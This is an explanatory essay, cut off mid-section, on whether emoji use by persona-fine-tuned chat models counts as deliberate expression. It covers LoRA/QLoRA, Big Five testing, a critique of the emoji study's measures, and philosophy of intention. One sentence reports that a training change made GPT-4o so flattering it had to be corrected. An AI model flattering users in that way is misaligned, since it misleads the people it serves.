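# Whether behavioural traits in fine-tuned language models reflect deliberate expression

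## What is persona fine-tuning, and why ask whether its effects are meant?

Persona fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model so that its answers show a chosen personality, such as an outgoing or an anxious one. Sometimes the model also picks up a habit that the trainers neither asked for nor knowingly put into the training material. The clearest case is in *From Text to Emoji*, where Jain, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on short opinion texts that, by their account, contained no emojis. Two of the models then used emojis in their answers, and the researchers concluded that they did so intentionally, to express the personality. If they are right, a fairly small chatbot began using emojis because they suited the character, even though its persona examples contained none. Otherwise, a more mundane process produced the emojis, and they only seem apt to a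 reader who already knows the intended personality.

### The stages at which a model learns

A language model is a very large formula that takes in a text and gives a probability for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) that could come next. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to such models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) write this as P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ), where xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, and θ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A model with a habit of using emojis therefore gives emoji tokens high probabilities in certain places, and training can create that habit only by changing θ.

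Language models are trained in stages, each with its own data. Most companies keep those data private, so the best illustration is Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the stages in *Olmo 3*. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly text from the web and academic papers. Next comes "midtraining", on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage that trains the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant.

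Instruction tuning turns the model into an assistant by training it on example requests paired with good answers. The Olmo recipe uses about 2.1 million of these examples, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the recipe. Some 300,000 of them come from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with a chatbot. Next, preference tuning takes roughly 150,000 pairs of answers, one rated better than the other, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *WildTrace* (2026) put 7-billion-weight Olmo models through these three stages, using a separate dataset for each stage, and had the model write eight answers to every prompt during reinforcement learning.

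Training stages overlap more than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in midtraining, so their model was trained on assistant-style text well before instruction tuning began.

Persona fine-tuning starts after all of this. Jain and colleagues used 4,000 training answers, 800 for each of five traits, on models that their developers had already turned into chat assistants. Their report that the training data contained no emojis refers only to these answers, which were the last and by far the smallest part of the text the models were trained on.

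Even so, the appearance of emojis is surprising. For each example answer, fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make every token in the answer more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. Because probabilities add up to one, making a full stop more probable at the end of a cheerful sentence takes probability away from the alternatives, including a smiling face. This effect alone should make emojis rarer after training on emoji-free answers. But the same adjustments also shift probabilities in sentences outside the training set, and nothing in the procedure checks those shifts. The emojis arose from these unchecked shifts, and one of several possible explanations is that the model meant to produce them.

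### LoRA and QLoRA

Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. Most persona fine-tuning uses a method that needs less, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to them.

Inside a model, most of the work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights. Write X for the numbers coming into one such step, W for the table of weights and Y for the result; the ordinary step is Y = XW. In the notation of Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, LoRA changes it to

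Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are two new, narrow tables and s is a fixed number that sets how strongly the addition counts. If W has h rows and o columns, L₁ has h rows and r columns, and L₂ has r rows and o columns. The number r, the rank, is small. Training changes only L₁ and L₂.

A table of 4096 by 4096, a common size, holds 16,777,216 weights. According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the size of the addition is the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. At rank 64, the value used in the emoji study, the addition has 64 × (4096 + 4096) = 524,288 trained numbers, about 3% as many as the original table.

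L₁ reduces the 4096 incoming numbers to 64, and L₂ expands those 64 back to 4096, so whatever persona training adds at this step depends on only 64 numbers. Hu and colleagues start one of the two tables at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first adjustment. They set s by dividing a chosen constant, alpha, by the rank; the emoji study's alpha of 16 gives an s of 0.25. After training, one can add sL₁L₂ to W to get a model of the same size and speed as the old one, as Jain and colleagues did before testing theirs. One can also subtract it again to recover the original.

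So the old weights stay in the sum, with everything that pretraining and instruction tuning put there. The addition can still have a large effect, because three per cent of a very large number is a large number, and a correction that acts at every token can change the character of a whole answer. But since the old weights remain, it is natural to ask how much of a new habit the addition created and how much it only allowed the old weights to express.

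QLoRA, the variant used in the emoji study, reduces the memory taken up by the frozen weights. Models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues store it in 4, which allows only 16 possible values, and they space those values to match the bell-shaped distribution that weights usually have. Each block of 64 weights also has its own scaling number, so an extreme weight reduces precision only within its block. The software converts each table back to 16 bits when it is used in a calculation, while L₁ and L₂ stay in 16 bits throughout. For a model with 65 billion weights, this cuts the memory for fine-tuning from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, which a single graphics processor can hold. The method is still in everyday use, including outside chatbots. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applies it to predicting what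 proteins do.

Storing weights in 4 bits rounds them, which changes a model slightly even before any persona training. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss on standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure traits such as emoji use. A careful comparison would be between the tuned model and an untuned one stored in the same rounded form.

### The Big Five and two kinds of question

Nearly all work on giving models a personality uses the Big Five, which describe a person by a position on five dimensions. Roughly, openness is curiosity and a taste for the new; conscientiousness is diligence and order; extraversion is sociability and enthusiasm; agreeableness is warmth and cooperation; and neuroticism is a tendency to worry and to have low or changeable moods. Some questionnaires reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability. Psychologists arrived at the five through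 factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of descriptions that tend to go together across many people. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, note that the scheme has rivals and critics, but use it as the best-tested starting point.

Researchers usually measure the traits with a questionnaire of personality-test items, which are statements whose answers count as signs of a trait. OpenStax's *Big Five Scale description* reproduces a short 20-item form, in which "Am the life of the party" is an item for extraversion and "Have frequent mood swings" is one for neuroticism. The respondent rates agreement with each item from 1 to 5. Half the items in that form are reversed, so that agreeing indicates less of the trait, to catch people who agree with everything. "Don't talk a lot", from a longer list, is a reversed item for extraversion,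 so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. Someone who gives 4 to the party item and 2 to the talking item scores 4 on both.

A model can take the same test. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave a model each item with the rating scale and compared the probabilities of "1", "2" and so on as the next piece of text, so the model did not need to write an answer. It is harder to say what the resulting number means. The version of the questionnaire on a Carnegie Mellon University page asks respondents to compare themselves with people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age, which a language model has no obvious way to do. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, point out that psychologists developed and validated these inventories for humans, and that it is unclear whether they apply to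 language models. Ye and colleagues deal with this difficulty in their review by defining a model's "personality" as a systematic pattern in its responses, without claiming that a psychological state underlies it. The word has the same meaning here.

The other kind of question is open. Jain and colleagues built their training data from questions asking for opinions on topics such as a city, an actor or a football team, and had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write answers that showed each trait. One of the samples they gave it as a guide is about bread, and the neurotic answer begins, "Bread sometimes makes me worry about the calories". Open answers have no built-in score, so a human reader, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or another language model has to judge them.

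The two kinds of question can give different results. A questionnaire item records which description of itself a model picks, while an open question records how it writes about another subject. A model fine-tuned on opinions about bread has been trained on open answers but not on the rating scale, so a change in its questionnaire score would show that the effects of training had spread beyond the format used. Testing only with questionnaires would have missed the emoji habit, because the answers are limited to numbers from 1 to 5.

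### Three ways to give a model a personality

Fine-tuning is one of three common methods for giving a language model a personality. The simplest is prompting, for example by telling the model to answer as a very outgoing person or showing it a few sample answers in that style. Serapio-García and colleagues did this with 104 adjectives, arranged so that they could ask for nine levels of a trait. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the personality lasts only as long as the prompt remains in the text.

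The third method works on the model while it runs. At each layer of the network, a list of numbers represents each token; the numbers are activations, and the whole list is the token's hidden state. Researchers look for a direction in these lists that goes with a trait. Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, which sets all three methods side by side, find it by averaging the activations for answers that show the trait, averaging those for answers that show its opposite, and subtracting. Such a direction is a persona vector. To use it, one adds a multiple of it to the hidden state as the model works:

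h ← h + αr

with h the hidden state, r the persona vector and α the strength. A negative α pushes towards the opposite trait, and too large an α in either direction produces gibberish.

Frising and Balcells rank the methods by cost and sturdiness. Training is expensive but holds up across many situations, prompts are cheap and easily upset, and changing activations is meant to fall in between. (QLoRA has made "expensive" a good deal less so.)

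For the question of intention, it matters more that a fine-tuned model can show a trait without being instructed to. If a prompted model is told to be outgoing and adds emojis, the instruction explains much of the behaviour, and one can delete it to see what changes. A fine-tuned model can give a bubbly answer to a question about bread when nothing in the text mentions extraversion. If anything plays the part of an aim in that case, it must be in the altered weights or the activations they produce, where nobody can simply read it.

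### What turns on the answer

Unrequested habits also appear in products that millions of people use. Frising and Balcells recall that in 2025 a change to the training of OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so flattering that the company had to correct it and publish an explanation. What needs to be corrected in such a case depends on what caused the habit.

Suppose a bank wants its assistant to be cheerful but not use emojis. If the emojis are a by-product of the persona training, the bank can probably solve the problem by blocking those tokens or adding some training examples. If they are deliberate expression, meaning that the model produces them because they convey cheerfulness, then blocking them leaves the cause in place, and the model would likely convey cheerfulness some other way, perhaps with a lot of exclamation marks. It might then work better to tell the model that the bank's customers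 find such things flippant.

The answer also affects how far to trust a model's reports about itself. Jain and colleagues showed the model a text it had generated, asked which five tokens mattered most for the trait, and used the reply as part of their evidence. If such replies reflect what actually produced the text, auditors can check a model easily by asking it. If they only repeat what any reader of the text would guess, an auditor who relies on them learns nothing about the cause and may be falsely reassured.

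The question also matters because users respond to a chatbot's manner. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many complained of a duller, more robotic personality that the company brought the old model back. Readers ordinarily learn something about a sender from a smiling face at the end of a message, and a user who reads a chatbot's emoji the same way may credit the system with more feeling or understanding than it has. Jain and colleagues see this danger and recommend telling users that the traits are engineered and "do not reflect genuine human emotions or intentions". That advice seems to conflict with their finding that the models used emojis intentionally. The two statements are compatible if "intentionally" means something weaker for a model than for a person, but someone would then have to define that weaker sense.

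## What did the emoji experiment find?

Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether fine-tuning gives a chat model a more dependable personality than prompting does. The emojis were an incidental finding when they ran the tuned models. The study therefore has a fair amount of data on how well each method produced a trait, but much less on why some answers included emojis.

### The data, the models and the training

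The training material extends PersonalityEdit, an earlier benchmark that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes as combining topics and traits with ready-made opinion texts. Its makers used only extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism because they thought openness and conscientiousness led to much the same opinions as agreeableness. Jain and colleagues added those two traits. For each of the five traits, GPT-3.5 wrote 800 answers for training and 200 for testing, making 5,000 in all.

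The questions follow one pattern, as in "Thinking about Egypt, What are your thoughts on Egypt?", and each topic has five answers, one per trait. The extraverted answers are effusive and use many exclamation marks ("I absolutely love Jena!"). The neurotic answers sound anxious, or sometimes irritable. Open and conscientious answers are harder to tell apart, since both tend to be polite remarks about rich histories and talented actors. In a few answers, GPT-3.5 said that as an AI it had no opinions.

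The researchers fine-tuned three chat models: LLaMA-2-7B-chat and the newer LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, both from Meta, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, from the French company Mistral. All three are small, with 7 or 8 billion weights. The training questions never name a trait, so the researchers must have tuned a separate copy of each model for each trait, fifteen copies in all. Training went through the answers twice, in batches of four, so 800 answers led to 400 small adjustments to the added weights. The researchers report one result per copy and don't mention repeating the training from a different random start.

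The format of the training text may have affected LLaMA-3's results. Jain and colleagues describe a single layout, which sets off the user's question with the markers that LLaMA-2 and Mistral use. LLaMA-3 normally uses other markers. If it was trained on the same layout, it learned its persona in a less familiar format than the other two models did, and that alone could make its results differ from theirs.

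For comparison, the researchers used in-context knowledge editing, which is a form of prompting despite its name. The prompt contained an instruction to exhibit a named trait, five sample answers (one per trait, none with an emoji) and then the question. They also ran the original models with no persona.

In a short check of other skills, both models did about as well after tuning as before, which rules out damage from training as the explanation for the emojis. On 200 school mathematics problems, LLaMA-2 went from 36% correct to 34%, and Mistral stayed at 44%. On 200 university-level questions in biology and computer science, LLaMA-2 rose from 38% to 40% and Mistral fell from 44% to 42%. Differences this small are well within chance for 200 questions.

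### How often the models used emojis

Neither the original models nor the prompted ones used any emojis on the test questions. After fine-tuning, LLaMA-3 still used none, but the other two models did, at rates that depended heavily on the trait. The table shows these rates alongside "alignment", the share of answers that a trained classifier assigned to the intended trait.

| Trait | Mistral: emojis | Mistral: alignment | LLaMA-2: emojis | LLaMA-2: alignment | LLaMA-3: emojis | LLaMA-3: alignment |
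|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.925 | 0.890 | 0.035 | 0.850 | 0 | 0.960 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.820 | 0.840 | 0 | 0.860 | 0 | 0.855 |
| Extraversion | 0.530 | 0.845 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0 | 0.925 |
| Agreeableness | 0.180 | 0.845 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.485 |
| Neuroticism | 0.575 | 0.985 | 0.255 | 0.975 | 0 | 0.985 |

It is not quite clear whether the emoji columns count sentences or whole answers. Jain and colleagues call the figure the emoji-to-sentence ratio and define it as the share of sentences that contain emojis, so they describe LLaMA-2's 0.995 as an emoji in nearly every sentence. In their abstract, however, they give the same figure as 99.5% of "test instances", meaning whole answers, which often run to two or three sentences.

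The figures suggest that the researchers counted answers, as the abstract says, rather than sentences. There were 200 test answers per trait, and every figure in the emoji columns is an exact multiple of 1/200, so 0.995 is 199 answers and 0.035 is 7. If the researchers had counted sentences, the totals would have varied, and only about one figure in five would have a 0 or a 5 in the third decimal place. The odds of all nine non-zero figures doing so by chance are about one in two million. LLaMA-2 therefore almost certainly put at least one emoji in 199 of its 200 extraverted answers, but the published figures don't show how many sentences had one.

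The prompted models used no emojis. If LLaMA-2 used emojis to show extraversion, one would expect some when the prompt explicitly tells it to be extraverted. Their absence is only limited evidence against intention, because models tend to copy the format of the samples in a prompt, and these samples had no emojis. Prompting also produced a weaker personality, with an alignment of 0.655 for LLaMA-2's extraversion, compared with 0.980 after fine-tuning.

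### Whether the emojis follow the trait

When the five traits are ordered by emoji use, the order in Mistral is nearly the reverse of the order in LLaMA-2. Mistral used emojis most for openness and conscientiousness, the two traits for which LLaMA-2 used them least. LLaMA-2 used them most for extraversion, which came fourth in Mistral. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.6, where 1 means identical and −1 means opposite. If emojis expressed the traits, both models should have used more of them for traits that people associate with emojis, which would have made the two orders roughly the same. With only five traits, the correlation could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the idea of a shared link between trait and emoji.

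Jain and colleagues interpret each result separately. They see LLaMA-2's lack of emojis for conscientiousness as fitting a trait linked to orderliness. Mistral used emojis in 82% of its answers for the same trait, and they describe those emojis as creative and productive ones, which also fits. Because this way of interpreting the results can fit both 0% and 82%, it doesn't predict much about how often a model will use emojis.

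One can defend the expressive reading by dropping the assumption of a shared order. Two outgoing people may show that trait differently, one by using emojis and the other by talking a lot, and so might two models with different training histories. This defence is reasonable, but it means the frequencies no longer count as evidence, because any set of frequencies would be compatible with expression in some style.

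The kind of emoji is better evidence of deliberate expression. Jain and colleagues report that LLaMA-2's emojis were positive for extraversion and more negative for neuroticism, and that Mistral's neurotic answers also included negative ones. The emojis suited the traits, but so did the words around them. In a neurotic answer, the speaker says the river makes them nervous, and a worried face is the most likely emoji after a worried sentence, whoever wrote it. Testing whether the persona itself affects the emoji would require holding the sentence fixed and changing only the persona, for example by giving the extraverted and neurotic copies the same half-finished answer and comparing the emojis they add. The study did not include this comparison.

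A model can reach high alignment without emojis. LLaMA-3 used none, yet its alignment was at least 0.855 for four of the five traits, about as high as that of the other models. LLaMA-2 used no emojis for conscientiousness and still reached 0.860.

### Two measures of personality, and their weaknesses

Most of the study's evidence that the personalities were real comes from two measures, and neither is well suited to judging emojis.

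The alignment score is a plain proportion. The researchers trained a classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, to read an answer and pick one of the five traits. With N answers, ŷᵢ the trait it picks for answer i and yᵢ the intended one, the score is

TA = (1/N) Σ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)

where the term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On the 1,000 held-out test answers by GPT-3.5 the classifier was right 91.9% of the time. Most of its errors were between openness and conscientiousness: it took 28 of 200 open answers for conscientious ones and made the opposite mistake 26 times. (The researchers also list a precision of 1.0 for every trait, meaning that no answer ever got a wrong label. Their own table of errors contradicts this. Of the 204 answers that the classifier labelled conscientious, 168 were.)

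The more serious weakness is that the classifier learned the traits from the same GPT-3.5 answers that the chat models trained on. A high score therefore shows only that a tuned model writes like GPT-3.5 did when asked for a trait, not that the model has the trait. When the researchers examined which words drove the classifier's decisions, they found that "contributions", "acknowledge" and "believe" counted towards agreeableness in a sentence about the First Indochina War. Those words may be agreeable in general, or they may just be words GPT-3.5 tends to use. By the researchers' account, the answers contained no emojis, so the classifier also could not learn what emojis indicate about personality. It must also choose one of five labels every time, so it assigns a trait even to an answer that shows none.

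For the second measure, the personality adjective evaluation, GPT-4, a larger OpenAI model, rated from 1 to 5 how well an answer reflected the intended trait. It did this for the tuned model's answer and for GPT-3.5's answer in the dataset, and the score is the average difference:

PAE = (1/N) Σ sᵢ

with sᵢ the rating of the new answer minus that of the old. Zero means that the model conveys the trait as well as the text it imitates. This has the advantage of a judge that didn't learn from the dataset. But GPT-4 knew the intended trait and rated only that one, so a generally enthusiastic answer could do well under several headings without anyone noticing.

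The two measures conflict on the most striking results, those for agreeableness and neuroticism. The classifier recognised only 13 of LLaMA-2's 200 agreeable answers (an alignment of 0.065), whereas picking labels at random would have got about 40 right. Yet GPT-4 rated those answers slightly more agreeable than the originals, by 0.135 points. For neuroticism, the classifier recognised 195 of 200 answers, but GPT-4 rated them 0.240 points less neurotic than the originals. Jain and colleagues suggest that neuroticism is more emotionally obvious and agreeableness depends more on context. That might explain the low alignment for agreeableness, but not GPT-4's rating. A simpler possibility is that LLaMA-2 expressed agreeableness in words that GPT-3.5 hadn't used.

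The answer to the study's main question also depends on the measure. Fine-tuning beat prompting on alignment in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and trait, but on GPT-4's ratings in only 9, mostly by small margins. It seems safe to conclude that fine-tuning changed how the models wrote and made them resemble the dataset, but how much more personality it gave them is less certain.

### Taking the emojis out, and asking people

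Jain and colleagues also ran a more direct test of whether emojis convey the trait. They took 15 texts, had GPT-4 rate them, removed the emojis and had it rate them again. For Mistral, the score was −0.7143 with emojis and −0.7857 without. For LLaMA-2, it was −1.8314 with emojis and −1.8571 without. GPT-4's scale starts at 1, so these negative numbers must be differences, presumably from the dataset's own answers as before.

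Emojis raised the score only slightly in both models. Three of the four numbers are exact fourteenths (−10/14, −11/14 and −26/14), which suggests that one text was left out. If so, the entire effect for Mistral is one point on the rating of one text. The fourth number, −1.8314, cannot be the average of 14 or 15 whole-number ratings and may be a misprint. The texts were also untypical. LLaMA-2's average over the full test was at least −0.240 for every trait, so a sample that averages about −1.8 consists of answers that GPT-4 rated as unusually poor examples of their trait.

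In this sample, then, the words conveyed nearly all of the personality to GPT-4, and the emojis added very little. The emojis could still be intentional, because people often deliberately add a smiling face to a message that is already plainly cheerful.

The human evaluation supports the opposite conclusion. Raters judged the emojis well aligned with the target trait in 95% of cases. The raters seem to have been the researchers, since no other reviewers took part, according to the ethics section. The researchers don't report how many emojis the raters judged or how often they agreed with one another. The raters also knew the intended trait when judging, which makes it easy to find a fit. Sparkles, for example, could suit an open person's sense of wonder, an extravert's high spirits or a conscientious person's pride in good work.

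The 95% figure has no baseline. It would mean almost nothing if the raters had also approved of 90% of Mistral's openness emojis when they were labelled "extraversion", but it would be impressive if they had approved of only 30%. A better design would hide the trait and ask outside raters to guess it from the emojis alone, where chance would give 20%. As it stands, the 95% is good evidence that the emojis were trait-congruent to people who knew which trait to look for.

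### Emojis and personality in people

The expressive reading also assumes that an extravert would use more emojis than an orderly or a shy person, but the largest study of this found otherwise. In *Mining the Relationship between Emoji Usage Patterns and Personality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed 75 million tweets by 71,823 users. For each trait, they compared the average share of tweets containing an emoji between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters of users.

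| Trait | Highest quarter | Lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 23.7% | 23.3% |
| Conscientiousness | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Extraversion | 22.5% | 27.3% |
| Agreeableness | 26.1% | 23.7% |
| Neuroticism | 25.8% | 22.3% |

Among people, extraverts used fewer emojis than introverts, and this was the largest difference for any of the five traits. The difference for openness was too small to pass the researchers' threshold for significance. Yet LLaMA-2 used the most emojis in its extraverted persona, and Mistral did so in its open one. LLaMA-2 matches people a little better on conscientiousness, which went with fewer emojis, and neuroticism, which went with more. The gap among people never reached five percentage points, while LLaMA-2 ranged from 0 to 99.5%.

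People's personalities showed more recognisably in which emojis they chose than in how many they used. Li and colleagues found that agreeable users favoured hearts, neurotic users favoured crying and weary faces, and extraverts favoured thumbs up and winks and avoided the crying face. In the models, too, the kind of emoji fitted the trait but the quantity didn't.

The Twitter study has a weakness much like that of the alignment classifier. A commercial program estimated users' personality traits from the wording of the same tweets, not from a personality test, so part of what looks like personality may be writing style. The researchers also excluded users with emojis in fewer than 5% or more than 95% of their tweets.

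Studies with actual questionnaires are much smaller, and Kennison, Fritz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emoji use in social media posts* that there are few of them. They surveyed two groups of X (formerly Twitter) users, of 76 and 245 people. Liu and Sun (2020), in *To Express or to End?*, gave questionnaires to 312 people and found that extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness and shyness were associated with different reasons for using emojis. Some participants also used more or fewer emojis depending on whom they were writing to and whether the chat was private or in a group.

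That last finding is the closest thing in these studies to evidence of deliberate use. A person who leaves out smiling faces when writing to an employer is considering their effect on the reader. Jain and colleagues cite both questionnaire studies to support the idea that emoji use is related to personality, but in their own experiment every question came from the same anonymous user in the same form, so the models had no occasion to adjust their emoji use to the reader.

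### From "not random" to "intentional"

No independent replication or published criticism of the emoji result seems to have appeared. Later in 2025, Handa and colleagues, a group that included some of the same researchers, built a new dataset with both high-trait and low-trait answers to compare methods of controlling personality. The emoji study used only high-trait answers. If the researchers had also trained a reserved persona, they could have checked whether LLaMA-2's emojis disappear when extraversion is low, or whether any brief fine-tuning on chatty opinions produces them.

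In the full paper, Jain and colleagues conclude that the emojis were "intentional and not random artifacts". Parts of their case are weak, but the case as a whole is stronger. The emojis appeared only after fine-tuning on apparently emoji-free answers, and their rate varied greatly with the trait being trained. They matched the persona's mood, whether cheerful or gloomy, and human readers thought they fit. When the researchers asked the models which tokens in an answer mattered most for the trait, the models listed emojis among them. The researchers also traced the emoji use to particular activations inside the models, and suggested that it came from informal text in pretraining and was amplified by fine-tuning.

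Much of this supports the first half of the conclusion. An emoji that appears in 199 of 200 answers from one copy of LLaMA-2 and in none of 200 from another is not a random glitch, though with only one training run per trait, it is unclear how far the trait itself was responsible. The second half, that the emojis are intended, follows only if every habit is either random or intended. A regional accent, for example, is regular, and listeners learn something from it, but most speakers don't produce it for that purpose. The emojis could be regular in that way, or they could be there because they convey the trait, as Jain and colleagues believe.

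## What would make a model's behaviour deliberate, and what test follows?

Calling an emoji "intentional" can mean several things, some much easier to support than others. The table lists five of these claims from weakest to strongest, using the smiling faces from the extraverted copy of LLaMA-2 as the example. The last column gives a case where the claim is true but the claim in the next row is false.

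| Claim | What it means for the emojis | A case that goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | They follow a pattern and are not random | A copy that ends every answer, on any subject, with the same flag |
| Trait-congruent | An observer thinks they fit extraversion | A smiling face that the model adds after any cheerful sentence, whatever its persona |
| Trait-caused | Activations that represent extraversion produce them | A blush, which embarrassment causes but which nobody performs in order to look embarrassed |
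| Deliberate expression | The model produces them because they convey extraversion, and would change its behaviour if they no longer did | A man who whistles to seem relaxed and hopes that nobody guesses why |
| Communicative | The model also means the reader to recognise that they are there to convey it | (the strongest claim) |

The counts and ratings in the emoji study are relevant only to the top two rows, because they come from the finished text. To show that the emojis are trait-caused, a researcher would have to find activations that represent extraversion, change them, and see the emojis change while the rest of the answer stayed the same. Even then it would be unclear what the emojis were for, because such activations might raise the probability of everything that usually accompanies outgoing talk, whether or not a reader learns anything from it.

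The order has exceptions. Someone trying to seem cheerful can choose an emoji that everyone finds odd, which is deliberate but not trait-congruent. Still, evidence for one row is never enough to establish the next, and philosophers have worked for decades on what more is needed.

### Acting for a reason

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three uses of the idea of intention, which Davidson (2001) lists in *Essays on Actions and Events* as acting with an intention, acting intentionally, and intending to act. The dispute about LLaMA-2's emojis is over the first, because it concerns what the emojis were for. Nobody suspects that a software error produced them, and nobody claims the model must have planned them in advance.

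According to *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that an agent who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. This attitude and belief form the "primary reason", which causes the action. Many philosophers of the time thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson did most to overturn that view, and the causal account is now dominant. In a well-known example, a man flips a switch to light a room and so alerts a burglar. He flipped the switch intentionally but did not intentionally alert the burglar, because no wish to do so helped cause the act.

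Applied to a model, the account requires something that works like a favourable attitude towards sounding extraverted and something that works like a belief that emojis sound extraverted. Persona fine-tuning could produce a minimal version of the attitude, since it makes extraverted-sounding text more probable. The model could get a minimal version of the belief from pretraining, which includes a lot of text in which cheerful people use emojis. The attitude and belief would then have to produce the emoji in the right way, and the account has difficulty with this last requirement.

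Davidson recognised that a desire and a belief can cause an act without making it intentional. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, retell his case of a climber whose companion is hanging from the rope. The climber knows that he could save himself by letting go, and the thought so upsets him that he lets go by accident. His wish to live and his belief about the rope caused the release, but he didn't intend it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner answer that by then he had no alternative, and they count an act as intended only if the agent had at least two acts available. This condition doesn't help with language models, which always have alternatives in the sense that they give some probability to thousands of tokens at every step. Davidson had once hoped for sufficient conditions for intentional action, but he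 later concluded that the freedom to act can't be defined without using the notion of intention.

In ordinary speech, a concept can help cause a word that the speaker didn't intend to say. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how psychologists think people produce words. A concept activates the word for it, but the activation also spreads to related words, so the concept of a dog also activates "bark", "cat" and "bone". Sometimes the speaker says a related word by mistake, such as "tennis bat" for a tennis racket. A model's representation of extraversion could similarly make smiling emojis more probable. The trait would then cause the emojis, and removing its representation would remove them, but the model would not be producing them for what they convey.

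### Commitment and prediction

In Michael Bratman's planning account of intention, an agent who forms an intention commits to it and stops considering conflicting options, even if one of them might have turned out better. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots do this. Developers tune chatbots to produce text that scores well with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, and this tuning does not obviously commit a chatbot to an outcome.

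On this account, an extraverted copy of LLaMA-2 acts deliberately only if something persists through its answer and constrains what comes later. If the model had settled on sounding outgoing and software then blocked its first emoji, it should try another way to sound outgoing. A model that chose each token afresh, without such a constraint, could produce the same answers when nothing was blocked.

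Daniel Dennett's standard is less demanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that the most effective way to predict and explain what some systems do is to treat them as if they had beliefs and goals, which he called taking the intentional stance. For the emojis, a simpler description predicts well. Someone who knows only that LLaMA-2's extraverted copy almost always adds an emoji will rarely be wrong about whether an answer contains one, and assuming that the copy wants to seem outgoing can't improve much on that. The assumption would become useful only where the two descriptions predict different behaviour, for example with a reader who cannot see emojis. The intentional stance therefore doesn't settle whether the published results reflect deliberate expression, but results from such situations would help.

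### Natural signs and messages

The communicative claim comes from Paul Grice, whose *Meaning* (1957) begins with two uses of the verb "mean". If spots mean measles, the patient must have measles. But three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake and there are empty seats. Grice called the first kind natural meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains that it involves a causal connection, as when smoke means fire. The bell has what Grice called non-natural meaning, which depends in some way on what people intend.

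Emojis could carry information the way smoke does, without being messages, even if the association is learned. Grice gives the example of a man who puts on a tail coat. People tend to do this before a dance, so anyone who sees him will conclude that he is going to one, but the coat doesn't mean "I am going to a dance" as a sentence would. The example fits the emojis well. Pretraining text links smiling faces with cheerful writers, and readers have learned the same link, so they can draw the right conclusion without anyone telling them anything.

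Grice required that the speaker intend an effect on the audience and intend it to come about through the audience's recognition of that intention. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene to mislead the detective doesn't meet this condition. He intends to produce a belief, but his plan works only if the detective doesn't recognise the intention. Grice also compared showing a husband a photograph of his wife with another man to drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would raise suspicion even if someone had left it lying about by accident, but the drawing works only if the husband realises that the artist means to inform him and isn't doodling.

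A frown can be either kind of sign. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure. A deliberate one may lead an onlooker to the same conclusion, but only if the onlooker takes it as meant to show displeasure. The two frowns can look identical, and anyone who has only the emoji study's test answers has roughly the same difficulty telling whether the model's behaviour is deliberate.

Grice's condition is less demanding than it sounds, because he denied that people go through elaborate mental steps whenever they talk. He wrote that an explicit plan is strong but not conclusive evidence of what someone means, since a speaker can plan to use a word in an unusual sense and slip back into the usual one. So if a model never writes "I will now add a smiling face to seem friendly", that doesn't count heavily against intention, and writing it wouldn't prove intention either.

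### Can a language model mean anything by what it writes?

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model could meet even a relaxed version of Grice's condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it could not, because language models lack even implicit intentions. An implicit intention, in their sense, is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour, and it requires no conscious plan. For example, if a woman's thought about a flying mammal explains why she says "bat", she implicitly intends the animal and not the piece of sports equipment.

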